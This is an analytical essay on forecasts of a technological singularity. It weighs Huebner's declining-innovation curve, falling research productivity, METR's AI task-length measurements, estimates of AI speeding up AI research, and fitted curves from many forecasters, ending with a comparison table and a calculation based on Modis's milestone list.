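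Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, strengthen the case for slow technological progress. They find that productivity has grown by constant amounts across many countries, and that professional forecasters' predictions fit this pattern better than they fit exponential growth. If technology kept improving by the same amount each year, equal to 1 per cent of today's level, the machines in the example would need about 186 years to reach 20 per cent growth, even with no shortage of resources. Growth would still accelerate, but it would never become infinite.

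A straight line fitted to data from economies where people do the research may not apply once machines do it. The calculation also assumes that machines can do every job, and the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that innovation keeps creating new tasks at which people are better. Nordhaus replies that sufficiently intelligent machines would also take over the automating of tasks, and could then automate new tasks faster than people invent them. Neither side can settle this from the history of output, because machines have never been able to do all the work.

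## Jonathan Huebner and the claim that discovery is slowing

If each discovery makes the next one harder, great discoveries may become less frequent, and a singularity could be remote or impossible. Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre in California, argued in 2005 that innovation had already been slowing for more than a century. His evidence was weak, but economists have since made a stronger case that research takes more and more effort. That alone doesn't delay a singularity, because the amount of effort put into research can also grow.

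### Innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Huebner took his data from *The History of Science and Technology*, a reference book by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans that lists 8,583 important events. He used the 7,198 most recent events, starting in 1453. For each year he divided the number of events by the world's population and called the result the rate of innovation.

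He then compared two possibilities. If technology has no limit, or only a very distant one, the rate should rise exponentially, because each new technology gives people more to build on. If there is a limit, the rate should rise until technology is halfway to it and then fall, forming a bell curve. His limit was economic. Engineers could dig a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, for example, but it would never earn back its cost.

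The data looked more like a bell. Huebner's fitted curve is

r = 15.11 × P^0.3078 × exp(−0.00001732 × P^0.6156 × (t − 1832)²),

where r is the number of events per year per billion people, P is the world's population in billions and t is the year. The last factor produces the bell, and the powers of P make it taller and narrower as population grows. The curve peaks in 1873. In 2024 it falls below three events per billion people, which was the highest rate of the Dark Ages.

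Huebner estimated that the world had reached 85 per cent of the limit by 2004, and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. If 7,198 events are about 85 per cent of the total, only about 1,300 remain.

### A falling rate and a rising total

Huebner's formula gives a different picture if we multiply the rate by the population again:

| Year | Events per billion people | Population | Events per year |
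|---|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 15.9 | 1.3 billion | 21 |
| 1950 | 13.1 | 2.6 billion | 33 |
| 1980 | 9.2 | 4.5 billion | 41 |
| 2004 | 5.4 | 6.4 billion | 34 |
| 2024 | 2.8 | 8.1 billion | 23 |

The number of events per year doubles in the century after 1873 and peaks around 1980, only ten years before the peak Modis found in his milestones. Even in 2024, the curve gives slightly more events per year than in 1873, the supposed height of innovation. In the Dark Ages, when the world had perhaps 300 million people, a rate of three events per billion people meant about one event a year.

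Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century had more innovations than the nineteenth. He also told the science writer Robert Adler that he was "certainly not predicting that the dark ages will reoccur in 2024". Adler's *Entering a dark age of innovation* (2005) quotes him alongside several critics.

A strict test of the 2024 figure would need a new edition of the book, compiled to the same standard, which was fairly low. The book has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. In 2024 a Chinese probe brought back the first rocks from the far side of the Moon, a launch tower caught a returning rocket booster, and neuroscientists published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. Finding another twenty events as important as a routine shuttle flight would not be hard, so the forecast was probably too low. But anyone who looks for recent events will find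 them, and Huebner said he didn't mean to predict exactly when the rate would reach a given level.

Population is the wrong divisor in any case. We need the total number of inventions to judge how fast the world is changing, because an invention made in one country can change life in all of them. To judge how hard discovery has become, we should divide by the number of researchers, because most people never try to discover anything. Huebner pointed out that dividing by income per person would make the decline 2.55 times as steep. He took this to mean that his result was conservative, but it also shows how much the result depends on the divisor.

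His two possibilities also leave out a third, in which discovery gets harder without ever reaching a limit. In the earlier example of the growth law for knowledge, where φ is −1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 per cent a year, knowledge grows by 0.5 per cent a year. Discoveries per researcher fall by 0.5 per cent a year while total discoveries rise by 0.5 per cent a year, and both trends continue forever.

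### What the critics said

Modis also replied to Huebner in *Discussion of Huebner Article* (2005), whose abstract describes the decline as a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. The rate per person could fall this way without anyone becoming less inventive. Suppose half a billion people live in industrial countries and make 20 important innovations a year, while another half a billion elsewhere make none. The world's rate is 20 per billion people. If the first group doubles to a billion and makes 40, while the second grows to 4 billion and still makes none, the rate falls to 8 per billion.

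John Smart, who ran a think tank on accelerating change, accepted Huebner's findings but thought they missed much of what had changed. According to Adler, Smart argued that progress increasingly takes place "under the hood", in computing that people no longer notice. A modern car looks much like an older one, but its makers use a lot of computation to design it, run the factory and manage the suppliers. Huebner answered that innovations historians of technology don't notice are probably minor.

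That may be true after a century, but historians writing in 2004 had not had time to see which recent work would matter. They had little reason, for instance, to list the neural network design that Schmidhuber and a colleague published in 1997, which phones later used to recognise speech. Such omissions could explain some of the fall at the end of Huebner's curve, but not why the rate was already lower in 1950 than in 1873.

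Kurzweil objected that Huebner's list of events was arbitrary, though he himself published a chart based on fifteen such lists the same year. Huebner's list does agree with at least one other. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* cites Woodley (2012), which found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's figures and those in Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. Murray's book stops at 1950, however, so it can't confirm Huebner's figures for later years.

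Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested measuring what technology can do, such as the speed of transport or the cost of computation. He said some of these measures have improved exponentially and some have not. Measuring capabilities avoids arguments over what counts as an event, but someone still has to choose the measures and decide how much each one matters.

### What patents show

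Huebner's second piece of evidence was the number of patents granted to US residents, divided by the US population. Using only US data has the advantage of leaving out poor countries with fast-growing populations. The series peaked in 1916 and then fell, which he took as support for a bell curve, although he noted an upswing in the 1990s.

The upswing continued, and by 2005 patents per head were back at 95 per cent of the peak, according to an extract from Smart's review of the paper in a forum thread by stbalbach (2005), *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*. In 2015 US residents received about 141,000 patents, or roughly 440 per million people. That is higher than anything on Huebner's chart, so the patent series is not a bell curve.

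It doesn't show that Americans have become more inventive than in Edison's time either. Patent law changed a lot over the period, as the Adam Smith Institute notes, and companies file patents for many reasons besides having a good idea.

The hyperbola that Bellina and colleagues fit to milestones ends in this century, but they find no end date in the total number of US patents. That total grew very fast until about 1860 and has grown exponentially since. They also count the codes that the Patent Office uses to label the technologies in each invention, and the number of codes grew only linearly, at least until 1980.

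This means that each new code comes with more and more patents. In their fitted formula, the number of new patents per new code is

e^(0.0000418 × C),

where C is the number of codes. With the 160,586 codes of 2020, this gives about 821 patents for each new one. With half as many codes, it gives about 29. One could read this as evidence that new kinds of technology are getting harder to find. But Bellina and colleagues treat patents as combinations of codes, and more codes allow many more combinations, so the number of patents would rise even if new codes were no harder to come by. Patent officials also decide when an invention needs a new code.

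Alexei Sharov, a geneticist, and Richard Gordon, a theoretical biologist, likewise found exponential growth. Their 2013 paper, *Life Before Earth*, is mainly about the complexity of genomes, which they trace back to an origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, long before the Earth formed. They argue that Kurzweil relied too much on computing, one of a few technologies that double in about a year. Such a technology attracts money while it limits progress elsewhere, and matters less once it is cheap.

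For civilisation as a whole, they prefer measures that grow more slowly. Scientific publications doubled every 15 years between 1900 and 1960, and patents double about every 25 years. From these figures they conclude that civilisation's "functional complexity" doubles about every 20 years. They expect that pace to stay the same and see no sign of a singularity.

These measures may track effort more than progress. By one estimate, the number of scientists grew tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, or doubled every 15 years. Publications doubled at the same pace, as they would if each scientist kept writing the same number of papers. The figures can't show whether the papers contained as much as before.

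### More researchers for the same progress

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) fixed the main problem with Huebner's measure by dividing progress by research effort, and called the result research productivity. For computer chips, progress means Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) reports that research productivity for chips fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because the industry put in about eighteen times as much research.

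For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and his co-authors found that research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had fallen, so research productivity was down by a factor of about 41. At that pace, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Other fields show the same pattern. Thorstad cites new drug approvals in the United States, which fell from more than 40 per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. In rich countries, spending on agricultural research rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15 per cent.

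Whether research productivity fell depends on how we measure progress. Bloom and his co-authors count percentage growth, so going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 is as much progress as going from a billion to 2 billion. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors by about 3 million. If we count the transistors added instead, each unit of research effort achieved well over 100,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971.

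The choice matters less for the economy. Philippon's finding that productivity grows by constant amounts implies that percentage growth will fall even if research is going as well as ever. But if 23 times as much effort produces the same yearly amount of progress, research productivity has still dropped 23-fold. Most research seems to have become harder, though it is unclear by how much.

The cause is less clear. New researchers take longer to learn what is already known, and they increasingly have to work in teams. A 23-fold increase in research probably also drew in some less talented people and led to more duplicated work. These are limitations of human researchers, and machines might not share all of them. Thorstad agrees that machines would cope better with large amounts of knowledge, but he thinks the main cause is the research problems themselves. He compares research to fishing in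 a pond, where the easiest fish get caught first no matter who is fishing.

### Does harder mean slower?

The AI researcher François Chollet took the argument furthest in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), which claims that exponentially growing effort produces only linear progress. He points out that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before, despite far more physicists. He also describes progress in AI as slow and linear. Weeks later, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the modern AI boom.

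Chollet supports his claim with a simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose the discoveries that add up to the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves a total impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

He calls this an exponential decline, but an exponential that falls from 801 to 310 would reach 120 at the next step. The total impact of the first k researchers in this setup is actually close to

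816 × √k,

which gives individual scores of 816, 338 and 260. Four times the effort therefore produces twice the impact, until researchers have collected about two-thirds of all there is. This is the growth law for knowledge with φ at −1. Exponentially growing effort would produce exponential progress at half the rate, and not the linear progress Chollet expected.

He also models an AI that improves itself. Each discovery makes it faster but is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, so the sum of the discoveries is finite, the AI's speed levels off, and its progress falls towards zero. The AI would do somewhat better with the difficulty from his own simulation. If its research effort grew in proportion to its knowledge, it would make linear progress until the supply of discoveries ran low. Neither version produces an intelligence explosion, but both assume a limited supply of discoveries.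 Chollet acknowledges that new fields can add to the supply and says he has no data.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, makes a similar point. If each generation of an AI improves by half as much as the last, the system may improve forever without getting beyond twice its original intelligence. For example, gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1. But the total can also grow without limit while the gains shrink, as in the series ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows very slowly. Whether diminishing returns impose a ceiling therefore depends on how fast they diminish.

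Walsh, a computer scientist, still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years. He doubted only that runaway self-improvement would follow. He also argued that being good at a task is different from being good at improving oneself, and noted that deep learning had not improved its own algorithms. That was true in 2016 but may not remain true.

Thorstad adds that better hardware hasn't made computers proportionally more intelligent. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites research on chess and Go in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength.

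Elo is a poor example, though, because its scale is logarithmic. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Walsh himself notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear on a logarithmic scale. Nobody has a natural unit of intelligence that would settle which scale to use.

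### Effort against difficulty

Thorstad takes a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the speed of improvement is effort divided by difficulty. Suppose each doubling of some capability takes H times as much research as the one before, and research effort per year grows by a factor of E from one doubling to the next. Each doubling then takes H/E times as long as the last. This is the ratio r from the arithmetic of shrinking intervals, so if H/E is below 1, the doublings converge on a date.

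Suppose the last doubling took ten years and each one takes twice as much research as the one before, so H is 2:

| Growth in effort per doubling (E) | Next three doublings | Time until end date |
|---|---|---|
| None (1) | 20, 40 and 80 years | No end date |
| 2-fold | 10, 10 and 10 years | No end date |
| 2.5-fold | 8, 6.4 and 5.1 years | 40 years |
| 4-fold | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 years | 10 years |

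Discovery gets harder at the same pace in every row, so whether the singularity arrives in 10 years, in 40 years or never depends only on how fast effort grows.

As long as people do the research, the amount of effort depends mostly on how much time has passed. If the number of researchers doubles every 20 years, each doubling in this example eventually takes 20 years, even if the first ones were much shorter. If the number stops growing, each doubling takes longer than the last. The evidence on research productivity is therefore a good argument against a singularity driven by human researchers, because their numbers can't grow faster than the population forever.

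Automation could change this by making effort depend on capability, as in Alexander's loop, where output buys machine researchers. Huebner thought the decline might reflect the limits of the human brain rather than of technology, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could reverse it. Thorstad is right that machine researchers would face the same shortage of easy discoveries, so H would stay high. But they could still speed up progress if their combined effort grew faster than the difficulty.

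The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity for chips was spread over about 21 doublings, so each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the last. If AI research were like that, machines twice as capable would need to do just over 14 per cent more research to keep the doublings from slowing down. For the whole economy, the estimates of Bloom and his co-authors imply that each doubling of productivity takes between eight and nine times as much research as the one before, an increase that would be far harder to match. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the one for AI.

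Research could also hit a bottleneck. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and the rest can't, the whole process can never go more than ten times as fast. Suppose AI speeds up nine-tenths of research in proportion to its capability, the last tenth stays as slow as before, and each doubling takes 14 per cent more research than the one before. After a doubling that took ten years, the next six take about 6.3, 4.2, 3.1, 2.6, 2.5 and 2.5 years. Later doublings take longer again, so there is no end date. After those six doublings, though, capability has grown 64-fold in about 21 years, instead of the 60 years it would have taken at the original pace.

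## AI task lengths: extrapolating a few years instead of many millennia

Lists of milestones can't show how quickly machines would do research, because people made every discovery on them. Some forecasters therefore extrapolate from a few years of tests on AI systems instead. They prefer data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR pays specialists to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and times the ones who succeed. AI systems attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to each system's results:

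p = 1/(1 + (m/H)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, m is the time a person needs for the task, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. If b is 1, the system succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as H, so a system with a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent time horizon of 4 hours.

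A time horizon of 16 hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people are new to each task, like a freelancer or a recent hire, and someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

The table shows selected models from OpenAI (GPT and o3) and Anthropic (Claude). METR (2026) published the first five figures in January, and the sixth is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The last is from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

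| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
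| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current figures for the first five models differ a little from these.

This growth has surprised even people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours, about a working week.

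### Is the doubling time shrinking?

The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January table gives 196 days per doubling since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Hyperbolic growth also has shrinking doubling times, but these three periods overlap and all end with the same models.

Much of the difference comes from a pause in progress after GPT-4. GPT-4o, released fourteen months later in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, an increase of only half a doubling. Over the next eighteen months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled six times. A trend that starts after the pause will therefore look faster than one that includes it.

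Time horizons may also have grown faster for a while because longer tasks were barely harder. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Consistent with this, the published time horizon doubled about every 80 days from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days from there to Claude Opus 4.5.

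Later growth has been at the slower of these two speeds. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, from the November update. On a simple hyperbola, a doubling time of 89 days in late November 2025 would have put the end date 178 days later, in May 2026. That date passed without a singularity. A steeper curve of the same family could end later, but METR found that a hyperbola fitted the models of 2019 to early 2025 much worse than an exponential did. METR also rejects a logistic curve because growth shows no sign of slowing, so tiny changes in the data greatly change the estimated ceiling.

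The data so far suggest that task lengths have grown exponentially, with faster growth since around 2024. Exponential growth doesn't become infinite at a finite time, so any date has to come from a threshold, such as tasks that take a working year. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 5.6 doublings beyond a working week. AI systems would reach that threshold in the spring of 2028 if task lengths double every 3.6 months, or at the end of 2029 if they double every seven months, as they did before.

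### Why the longest readings are unreliable

In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and used estimates for the rest. When a system succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which its fitted success rate falls to 50 per cent lies beyond most of the data, so a few results can change the estimate substantially. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, which is about 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

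The November update added longer tasks, which should help. The doubling time is also more reliable than any single time horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every estimate by the same amount shifts the trend by about four months without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

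A system's time horizon would be infinite if it succeeded on more than half of the tasks at every length, because its success curve would never fall to 50 per cent. Such a system would have caught up with people on long projects, which is closer to Kendiukhov's "weak" singularity than to runaway growth. So even if someone found a hyperbola in these data, the date at which it reached infinity would not be the date of an intelligence explosion.

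Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that, unlike the Celsius scale, no measure of AI has equal steps. An extra hour of time horizon might be a large gain in ability or a trivial one. If he is right, a straight line on METR's chart shows that AI is improving but can't show whether the improvement is speeding up.

### Tests with answers and work without them

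A computer can check the results of most of METR's tasks. AI companies train their models heavily on such problems, so the models may be better at them than at other work. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

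The research group Epoch AI got a similar result when it tried six models on its own office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, which included the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of tasks in the company's own research that agents complete on their own rose between March and October 2026. It rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those that take four to eight. Success also varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79 per cent of the tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those in writing the code that runs finished models.

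We can fit METR's curve to those four percentages, but the result is only a rough guide because a curve fitted to two points per month passes through them exactly. If the typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the 50 per cent time horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. That is not much slower than on METR's tasks, but it started from a far lower level. The 80 per cent time horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

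The technology writer Ramez Naam criticises these charts mainly on grounds of reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he puts the 80 per cent time horizon at 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty tools and impossible requests, and at nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 33 and 41 times as long. The gap alone would not cause a long delay, since even a factor of 100 is only seven doublings, or about two years at METR's pace. Naam's more serious point is that the 80 per cent time horizon on real work is growing much more slowly than the forecasts require.

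He may be right, but OpenAI's figures aren't enough to tell. The news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) says OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If researchers now hand over harder tasks, the success rate understates the progress.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI's ability to complete longer tasks matters to a singularity mainly because AI research consists of tasks. Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up that research, and by more as the AI improves. METR's earlier study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

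Two companies have begun to report how much of their research their models do. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Even when a model leads a piece of work under human supervision, the company as a whole may not get faster.

METR tried to measure the overall effect in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which it spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the score of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic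 using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

This is the best evidence so far that the loop has started, but readers can't check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI speeds up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much.

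*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending explains much of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledges growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

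OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. On its internal version of Epoch's index, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, but the two figures come from different calculations.

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, but the two numbers are compatible. Four-fifths of METR's speed-up would make research about 1.7 times as fast. The result would be the same if AI did a little under half of the work 12 times as fast and did not affect the rest. Further gains would then depend on the work AI has not sped up, which, judging by OpenAI's account, includes most of the key ideas. METR saw no evidence of serious bottlenecks in the next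 twelve months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion.

A single doubling of the pace is not a singularity, and it looks the same whether the index is growing exponentially or heading for infinity at a finite date. Suppose an index was rising by 14 points a year and, after a gain of 20 points, is rising by 28 a year. If the pace doubled because a year passed, with bigger budgets and new working habits, and it keeps doubling every year, the index grows exponentially. If the pace doubled because the models became 20 points better, and each further 20 points doubles it again, the next 20 points take about six months, the following 20 take three, and the formula reaches infinity in just over a year.

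The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, favours the faster reading. He says a naive extrapolation of METR's result puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Anthropic's estimates rose from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation to 1.7 in the next, and METR's later estimate was 1.9. But the estimates span only a few weeks, and the last increase came from adding unreleased models, so the rise may reflect better measurement more than faster research.

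Anthropic's safety policy has thresholds for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### An S-curve fitted to famous AI systems

The argument for a distant date has a recent version too. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, treat the history of AI as a series of waves, each an S-curve with its own ceiling. They add the curves together:

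L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

L is the cumulative number of famous AI systems by year t. Each wave i has a ceiling aᵢ, a midpoint mᵢ when it grows fastest, and a width wᵢ. Jin and colleagues fitted three waves to data from 1950 to 2023. The first two contribute about 15 and 63 systems. The third, deep learning, contributes about 1,665 and has its midpoint in mid-2024. Jin and colleagues expect this wave to fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a theoretical breakthrough starts another, and they conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

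Modis's curve had the same weakness. The data stop in 2023 and the third wave's midpoint is in 2024, so the wave's slowdown comes entirely from the formula. The formula also can't forecast a fourth wave, because the modeller chooses the number of waves.

The fit doesn't rule out a singularity either. Jin and colleagues compared their model with a log-periodic power law, a formula physicists have used to study financial crashes, in which growth becomes infinitely fast at a definite date. The power law had an R² of 0.9995, compared with 0.9996 for the three-wave model. This difference is too small to give a reason to prefer a curve that levels off over one that reaches a singularity.

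Jin and colleagues support their midpoint with the number of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, which gives a midpoint of late 2024. But counts of papers and famous systems measure activity, which can level off while capability grows. A few large companies could replace many small teams, and their next model would still count as one system, however capable it was. Since 2023 the time horizon has grown from a few minutes to about a working week, which a count of systems doesn't measure. Activity can also grow without much progress, as the falling productivity of research shows. A slowdown in either count would therefore be weak evidence about the date of a singularity.

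### What the expert dates refer to

Forecasters who study AI directly still disagree by decades. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts from a panel of experts and from superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The experts' median date for general AI was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Both dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and both use a demanding definition, under which AI has to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

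The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a much faster scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In it, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The group has since revised its forecasts. It relies heavily on METR's data, which it called "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

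Part of this gap comes from differing definitions. An automated coder, a machine that beats most professionals at every kind of desk work, and a singularity are separate events. Someone could consistently expect the automated coder in 2028 and the broader machine in 2050, because programs are easy to test and much other work isn't. A singularity might never follow if research then runs into limits that more intelligence can't remove.

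The rest of the gap is a real disagreement about the feedback loop. In *AI 2027*, automated programmers speed up AI research so much that the other events follow within months, whereas the institute's definition includes no assumption about what comes before or after general AI. The original scenario requires AI to surpass the best programmers by March 2027. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents still failed three-quarters of the tasks that involved writing code to run its models.

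## What the forecasts share and where they part

The AI forecasts of the past few years use very short records, while the older forecasts go back centuries or even billions of years. Here are the main ones side by side, ordered by the first date each gives, with those that have no end date last:

| Forecaster | What they counted | Period | Curve | Date | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
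| Adams | Phases of thought | 1600–1900 | Each phase is the square root of the last | 1921 or 2025 | Both dates passed |
| Panov | Revolutions in life and society | 4 billion years ago to 1991 | Each phase 2.67 times shorter | 2004 | Date passed |
| Bellina and colleagues | Panov's list and Modis's older list | Up to the 1990s | Hyperbola | 2016 and 2058 | First date passed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | People | AD 1–1958 | Hyperbola | 2026 | Date passed with 8.3 billion people |
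| Korotayev | The same two lists | Up to the 1990s | Hyperbola | 2027 and 2029 | No clear burst of milestones |
| Schmidhuber | Great events in computing and history | 38,900 BC to 2000 | Each interval half the last | 2030–2040 | Step due in 2015 was too vague to test |
| Kurzweil | Computing power per dollar | Twentieth century | Double exponential with a threshold | 2045 | Open; he kept the date in 2024 |
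| Roodman | World output | 10,000 BC to 2019 | Hyperbola with random shocks | 2047 | Growth about half what the curve needs |
| Hawkins | "Mindsteps" | Prehistory to 1926 | Each interval a quarter of the last | 2053 | Step due in 2021 was too vague to test |
| Hanson | World output | Past 2 million years | Jumps between exponentials | Within about a century | No jump yet |
| Nordhaus | American economic data | 1929 to the 2010s | Accelerating growth with a threshold | About 2100 or later | Few early signs |
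| Grinin and colleagues | Phases of production | 38,000 BC to 1995, plus forecasts | Hyperbola | 2106 | Next speed-up due in the 2030s |
| METR | Length of tasks AI can complete | 2019–2026 | Exponential | No end date | Growth continues |
| Sharov and Gordon | Publications and patents | Since 1900 | Exponential | No end date | No clear test |
| Jin and colleagues | Famous AI systems | 1950–2023 | Three S-curves | Not in the foreseeable future | Slowdown due by 2035–2040 |
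| Huebner | Innovations per person | 1453–2004 | Bell curve | Never | US patents per head passed their old peak |
| Modis | Milestones | 700,000 years ago to 2023 | S-curve | Never | Next milestone due in about 2050 |

Forecasters who extrapolate to a date for the singularity tend to get a near one. Panov's date was one year away when he presented it, Korotayev's about ten, Adams's first date 12, Roodman's 27, Schmidhuber's at most 37, Kurzweil's 40 and von Foerster's 66. People writing between 1909 and 2020 can't all have lived just before the singularity, so the method itself may produce nearby dates.

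### Fourteen milestones and one rule

The list of 14 milestones in Modis's 2026 paper is convenient for testing this. It runs from the domestication of fire, 700,000 years before 2000, to AI in 2023, and the 13 intervals between milestones shrink from 400,000 years to 28. The dates below extend his table by assuming that the intervals keep shrinking by their average ratio. Modis expects the opposite, so these dates are not his.

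To get from 400,000 to 28 in 12 equal steps, we have to multiply each time by

r = (28/400,000)^(1/12) = 0.45.

By the formula for intervals that shrink at a constant ratio, the time left after the last milestone is

S = L × r/(1 − r) = 28 × 0.45/0.55 = 23 years,

so the series converges in 2046. This is one year from Kurzweil's 2045, but only by coincidence, because his date comes from the price of computing.

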